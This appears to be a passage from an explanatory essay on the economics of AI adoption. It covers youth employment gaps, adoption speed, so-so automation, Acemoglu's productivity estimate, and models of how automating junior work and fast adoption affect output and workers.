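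The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, finds most of this difference in education, health care and public administration. The ADP sample overrepresents large clients and exposed occupations, so 19 per cent is not a reliable figure for the country.

Research from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, which is close to the American pattern. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving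 youth hiring decline* (2026). The Canadian result is a reason not to attribute every fall in youth hiring to AI, though it doesn't rule out an effect in particular occupations.

### Whether institutions set the speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that better models don't necessarily lead to fast adoption. People have to learn to use a technology, organizations have to rearrange their work around it, and laws and professional rules have to change. These changes take years, and longer where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of a tool hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It did well in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. After experiences like that, a hospital has good reason to adopt the next tool slowly, even if it is better.

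Generative AI has gained users faster than the internet or the personal computer did. Bick and colleagues found that 39 per cent of working-age Americans used it in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet took about two years on the mass market to reach 20 per cent, and the personal computer about three. But a computer cost well over a thousand dollars, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these figures don't measure how much people use AI. They cite Bick and colleagues' own estimate that workers used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

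A second reply is that individuals don't wait for institutions, as Scott Alexander and colleagues argue in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The gap between workers' and firms' reported use supports this, and health care provides some evidence too. According to Kent Applied, the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent in less than a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. If regulation and caution held back every use of AI, this sector should have been among the slowest. But much of that use could be note-taking and billing, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for decisions such as diagnosis.

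Workers can start using a chatbot without permission, but managers, and sometimes regulators, have to decide whether it can pay refunds or send replies that nobody checks. This is why the evidence seems to favor Alexander and colleagues on how quickly people try AI and, so far, Narayanan and Kapoor on how quickly ordinary firms hand over whole tasks.

Anthropic's experience shows that an organization can hand a large part of its work to AI within months, so adoption doesn't always take forty years of reorganization, as it did with electricity. But this was possible mostly because Anthropic had skilled staff, quick tests and no outside customers for the work. Most other firms have not done anything similar, though they can rent models much like the ones Anthropic uses.

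AI might remove some of these obstacles itself, for instance by connecting to a firm's records or working as Aschenbrenner's drop-in employee. The Census data don't show this happening yet. The slope was about 0.5 both between 2023 and 2025 and over the past year, although the models improved greatly. But the survey could easily miss such a change, because it counts a firm once whether it has one chatbot user or a thousand agents. The 52-fold growth in tokens on OpenRouter this year suggests that use is growing mainly among those who already use AI.

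To settle the argument, researchers would need to track, at the same firms each year, the share of each task that AI completes without a person checking it. Bonney and colleagues have made a start by measuring AI use by business function and worker task. Counting the firms that use AI is a crude test for now. If the slope stays at 0.5, about 38 per cent of US firms will be using AI at the end of 2027. If AI starts to make its own adoption easier and the slope doubles, about 53 per cent will be.

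## What small and large advantages do to output and wages

Even if most firms adopt AI, the economy may gain very little from it. Suppose the billing firm hands all 250,000 of its yearly complaints to AI. Software then does the work of twenty representatives, but the firm saves only 20 cents a complaint, or $50,000 a year, on work that used to cost almost $900,000. It spends the rest on computing and review.

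### The first-order rule

When AI takes over a set of tasks, the effect on the whole economy is roughly

gain in output = share of the economy that the tasks account for × cost saving on them

Suppose an economy with $100 of output spends $5 on tasks AI can do. If AI does them 1 per cent more cheaply, they cost $4.95, and the economy can use the 5 cents it saves to make something else. Output rises by 0.05 per cent. If AI halves the cost, the economy saves $2.50, and output rises by 2.5 per cent.

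| Cost saving | Share of these tasks done by AI | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| Just below zero | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 100% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 2.5% |

All the work moves to AI at the break-even point, where the gain is close to zero. Almost all of the gain comes later, as AI gets better at tasks it already does. Restrepo treats such improvements, like replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, as separate from automation. They raise output without taking tasks away from anyone. If cheaper computing cut the billing firm's running cost from $3.39 to about $1.70 a complaint, the firm would save another $424,000 a year, more than eight times the original saving, and no additional representatives would lose work.

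Across the economy, a small improvement in AI usually lowers the cost of tasks it already does and makes it worth using for some new ones. Suppose AI already does tasks that used to account for 10 per cent of output, at half the old cost, and its cost then falls by 5 per cent. The saving on those tasks adds about 0.25 per cent to output. If the same price cut makes AI worth using for tasks that account for another 1 per cent of output, the average saving on these is only about 2.5 per cent, so they add 0.025 per cent. The tasks AI already did provide ten times as much of the gain as the new ones, but all the newly displaced workers come from the new ones.

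The rule is accurate only for small changes. If people buy more of what has become cheaper, a large saving adds more than the rule predicts. In the first example, a 50 per cent saving would add 3.5 per cent to output if people kept spending the same share of their income on the cheaper tasks.

### Displacement, productivity and self-checkout

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divide automation's effect on workers into two parts. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks to machines, which lowers demand for the people who did them. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labor in other tasks when cheaper production raises output. Displacement depends on how many tasks are automated, while the productivity effect also depends on how much money automation saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology that is just productive enough to adopt "so-so automation", because it displaces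 workers but saves little.

In Restrepo's model, automation can't lower the average wage, because firms can always buy more machines at the same price and competition passes the savings on to workers. But it can lower the wages of a particular group, only if the saving is small and the group can't easily move to other tasks.

In a small occupation, workers' wages depend far more on whether they can move to other tasks than on how much money AI saves. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of the tasks in an occupation that earns 2 per cent of all pay. If these workers couldn't take on any other tasks, the economy's output would have to rise by about 10 per cent to keep their wages from falling. But the tasks they lost account for only 0.2 per cent of all pay, so even free AI would raise output by far less than that.

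Self-checkout kiosks are the standard example of so-so automation. Brown explains in *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it* that Acemoglu thinks stores install them partly because they shift work to customers. Suppose scanning a basket costs the store $1 with a cashier and 95 cents with a kiosk. The store saves 5 cents by using the kiosk. If the customer spends two extra minutes and values that time at $10 an hour, the customer loses 33 cents, so the store and the customer together are 28 cents worse off.

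Acemoglu also blames hype, and companies that accept a poor return now because they hope to learn something useful. That hope is sometimes reasonable. He expected kiosks to become efficient within ten or fifteen years, once they could read a cart's contents without scanning. Many cashiers would already have been replaced by then, so the improvement would mostly raise output rather than displace more workers.

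The evidence that such machines displace workers is better than the evidence that they save little. Restrepo reports that specialized machinery (including self-checkouts), specialized software and industrial robots explain half of the fall in labor's share of income across US industries between 1987 and 2016. That figure doesn't isolate self-checkouts, and Brown's article gives no measurements to support Acemoglu's judgment of them. The best evidence of small savings is Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that automation has raised average US wages by only 6 per cent since 1980. But that estimate comes from a model, and robots, at least, seem to have cut the cost of the tasks they took over by about 30 per cent.

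### Acemoglu's 2024 estimate

Acemoglu applied the first-order rule to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied four numbers: the share of tasks AI could affect (19.9 per cent), the share of those for which using it would be profitable (23 per cent), the share of labor cost it would save on the profitable tasks (about 27 per cent), and labor's share of those tasks' total cost (57 per cent). The product, about 0.7 per cent, was his upper estimate for the gain in productivity over ten years. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he lowered it to 0.55 per cent to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

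Because the formula is a product, doubling any input doubles the result. The table shows what happens when the inputs change.

| Inputs | Tasks affected | Profitable share | Labor saving | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Shared systems | 19.9% | 88% | 27% | 2.7% |
| Larger saving | 19.9% | 23% | 64% | 1.7% |
| Both changes | 19.9% | 88% | 64% | 6.4% |
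| Both, with twice the tasks | 39.8% | 88% | 64% | 12.8% |

The 23 per cent figure now looks like the weakest input. It comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision and applies when each firm builds its own system. A firm that rents a language model is closer to the study's case of firms sharing a system, where the share was at most 88 per cent.

The 64 per cent comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which projects that AI will raise workers' productivity by 175.1 per cent. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the labor cost of each unit by 64 per cent. The paper instead uses 175.1 per cent as the cost saving in Acemoglu's formula and leaves out the 23 per cent. The resulting gain of 19.9 per cent is too high, because no technology can save more than 100 per cent of a cost.

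The number of tasks affected has probably risen as well, since agents can now do long projects that the chatbots of 2023 could not. A gain of several per cent over ten years therefore seems more plausible today than 0.7 per cent, provided firms hand the work over to agents. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and reached a very different forecast because they chose different inputs.

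*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the formula leaves out the most important ways AI could raise output. The formula has no term for AI speeding up research, for example, or for work that nobody could do before. Acemoglu also puts great weight on new work. In June he told Fortune (2026) that marginal improvements add little even when automation is widespread, especially if integration costs reduce the gains, and that the real opportunity is AI that lets workers do things they couldn't do before.

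By October 2026, according to a revised text of *The Tragedy of Productivity*, he accepted that AI agents had arrived faster than he had expected, but maintained that firms were still slow to use them in production. In August he had told Fortune (2026) that there was little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and that AI still needed "a lot of detailed babysitting".

### When automating junior work lowers output

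Even the worst so-so automation adds a little to output under the first-order rule. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows how such automation could make an economy poorer in the long run, because people learn senior work by doing junior work.

In their model, people work for two periods and choose between two careers. In one, they start in junior jobs and move up to senior ones, which only people with junior experience can do. In the other, experience makes no difference and pay stays flat. Machines can do junior tasks but not senior ones. Once firms use the machines, a junior worker can't earn more than a machine costs. Senior workers gain, because cheaper junior work makes them more productive.

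If machines cost a fraction s less than junior workers, junior pay falls by that fraction. If seniors initially receive two thirds of career pay, their pay rises by a factor of 1/√(1 − s). Suppose a junior earns $30,000 a year and a senior $60,000, and young people value a dollar of senior pay at 50 cents today because it comes about twenty years later.

| Cost saving | Junior pay | Senior pay | Total | Value to a young person |
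|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| 3% | $29,100 | $60,921 | $90,021 | $59,561 |
| 30% | $21,000 | $71,714 | $92,714 | $56,857 |

With a saving of 3 per cent, total pay hardly changes, but more of it comes late in life, so the career is worth $439 less to someone choosing it, and some people will pick the other career. Someone who was undecided between the two before automation must have been able to earn $40,000 in each period of the other career, since that is also worth $60,000 to a young person. But that career pays only $80,000 in total. Pay in the model equals what a worker adds to output, so each person who switches lowers output by about $10,000, counting one year from each period.

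Each person who stays adds only $21 to output, so output falls if more than about one person in 480 switches. In a version of the model fitted to the US economy, Asriyan and colleagues assume that a 1 per cent fall in a career's value reduces the number of people in it by about 0.75 per cent. At that rate, about one in 180 would switch. If we ignore changes in interest rates and differences in ability, automation in this example lowers output unless the saving reaches 7 or 8 per cent. At 30 per cent, the gain easily outweighs the loss, even though fewer people choose the career.

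The loss in output takes a generation to appear. Output rises at first, because the economy still has all its experienced workers and now has cheaper junior work. It falls when a smaller group of juniors reaches senior age. Today's senior workers benefit throughout, since they get the higher senior pay without having worked for the lower junior pay. Any policy that prevented the fall in output would therefore hurt someone, and in that sense the outcome is efficient.

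The result depends heavily on which tasks the machines can do. Automating senior work has the opposite effect because it raises junior pay and attracts people to the career. Asriyan and colleagues show that the result still holds if people live longer, can't borrow freely, or can enter senior jobs directly but do them less well.

They also apply the model to industrial robots, which they estimate could do 21 per cent of junior tasks and 6 per cent of senior ones. At a cost saving of 30 per cent, output rises by 2.6 per cent. It would have risen by about 3.5 per cent if people had chosen careers by total pay, regardless of when they received it. In this version, the alternative to the career is staying out of paid work, and the share of people in the labor force falls by 4.5 percentage points, nearly as much as it actually fell among American men aged 20 to 59 between 1980 and 2019. Other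 causes surely contributed to the actual fall, so the model probably exaggerates how many people robots drove out of work.

The data on US industries fit the theory but don't prove it. Where robots threatened mostly junior work, employment fell more, the average worker got older, and pay rose more steeply from one year to the next. An industry one standard deviation above average in this respect lost about 10 per cent more of its jobs. But we would expect fewer and older workers even if young people still wanted these careers and firms had stopped hiring them. The same is true of the recent fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI.

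The predicted harm is a concern mainly with technologies that stay only slightly better than existing methods for decades. If AI's cost fell by 5 per cent with each new model, AI would pass the 7 or 8 per cent mark after two releases, long before the supply of experienced workers had changed much. The harm would last longer if AI's savings on junior work stayed small, for instance because senior workers had to spend so much time reviewing its output.

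### Why human tasks limit the gain

Large savings can disappoint for another reason. If producing something takes both automated and human tasks, an abundance of one doesn't make up for a shortage of the other. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth by Epoch AI, represents this by combining all the economy's labor tasks into a single quantity,

T = (average of Tᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

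where Tᵢ is the amount of task i that people and AI do, and ρ is a negative number. The further ρ is below zero, the harder it is for more of one task to make up for less of another. *GATE* uses −0.65 by default. Output is proportional to T^0.65 when the amount of buildings and equipment stays the same.

Suppose AI can do half of all tasks, and people keep doing the other half as before. If AI increases the amount of work done on its half tenfold, output rises by 63 per cent. A hundredfold increase raises output by 90 per cent, and no increase can raise it by more than 100 per cent. Improving AI at tasks it already does therefore brings large gains at first and very small ones later, unless AI also learns new tasks.

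The limit on output is higher if the people whose tasks AI has taken can help with the remaining tasks. The table shows this limit as a multiple of original output, assuming AI does its share of the tasks in unlimited amounts.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Workers can't move | Workers move freely | Workers move freely, ρ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
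| 90% | 10 | 45 | 6 |

Going from half of all tasks to nine tenths raises the limit much more than any improvement within the first half could. But the numbers depend heavily on ρ, and nobody knows its value. Epoch AI took the default from estimates for whole economies, which may not describe how easily one task can replace another. It considers anything from −5 to −0.2 plausible. The table also holds equipment fixed, although in the full model the economy can invest some of its extra output in more equipment and computing.

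*GATE* omits new kinds of work and any effect of AI on research outside AI itself, so it could underestimate growth. But bottlenecks may also limit research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI automates both production and the search for ideas, yet growth stays slow for a while because productivity improves slowly in the tasks that still need people.

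### When faster adoption does harm

Whether fast automation is better than slow also depends on how quickly workers can move. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two paths that both end with AI doing 35 per cent of labor tasks. Adoption goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level in 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. The paths have slopes of 0.3 and 1.0 on Griliches's S-shaped curve, compared with about 0.5 for US firms' use of AI.

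In the model, displaced workers have to retrain, but the country can retrain only about 2.6 per cent of its workforce a year. The slow path displaces that many people a year at its peak, and the fast path displaces 8.75 per cent. As the queue for retraining grows, some people give up and leave the labor force for good. On the slow path, 8 per cent of displaced workers do so, compared with 26 per cent on the fast one. The extra people who leave on the fast path make up nearly 6 per cent of the workforce.

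Faster adoption also brings the productivity gain sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that faster adoption is worthwhile if AI eventually raises output per worker by at least 12.0 per cent. The threshold falls to 7.2 per cent if we count the value people get from time out of work, which he puts at 58 per cent of their earnings. The tasks still to be automated account for about 19 per cent of output, so by the first-order rule AI would have to do them at about 63 per cent lower cost than people to reach the 12.0 per cent gain, or 38 per cent lower to reach 7.2 per cent. If AI were only slightly cheaper than people, slower adoption would be better by either measure.

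The thresholds depend on inputs that nobody can measure yet. The 7.2 per cent figure falls to 3.8 if AI eventually does 25 per cent of tasks instead of 35, and rises to 9.9 if it does 45 per cent. Doubling the capacity for retraining lowers the figure from 7.2 to 3.4 per cent. Halving the capacity raises the figure to 9.0, but much deeper cuts lower it again, because so many people would then give up even on the slow path. The model assumes that automation displaces people who already have jobs, but so far firms seem to have responded to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people, who don't join a queue for retraining in the same way.

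An individual firm has no reason to consider the queue. On the slow path, displacing one more worker at the peak costs that worker and the others in the queue a total of 2.51 years of average earnings, compared with 1.22 years if the displacement happens five years later. Waiting would save workers 1.29 years of earnings, or about $58,000 at a customer service representative's pay.

If the billing firm switched at the peak instead of waiting, it would gain about $2,500 a year for each representative it replaced, or $12,500 over the five years. The workers would lose more than four times as much. For the firm's gain to cover the workers' losses, AI would have to save about 93 cents a complaint, or 26 per cent of what a representative costs, instead of 20 cents.
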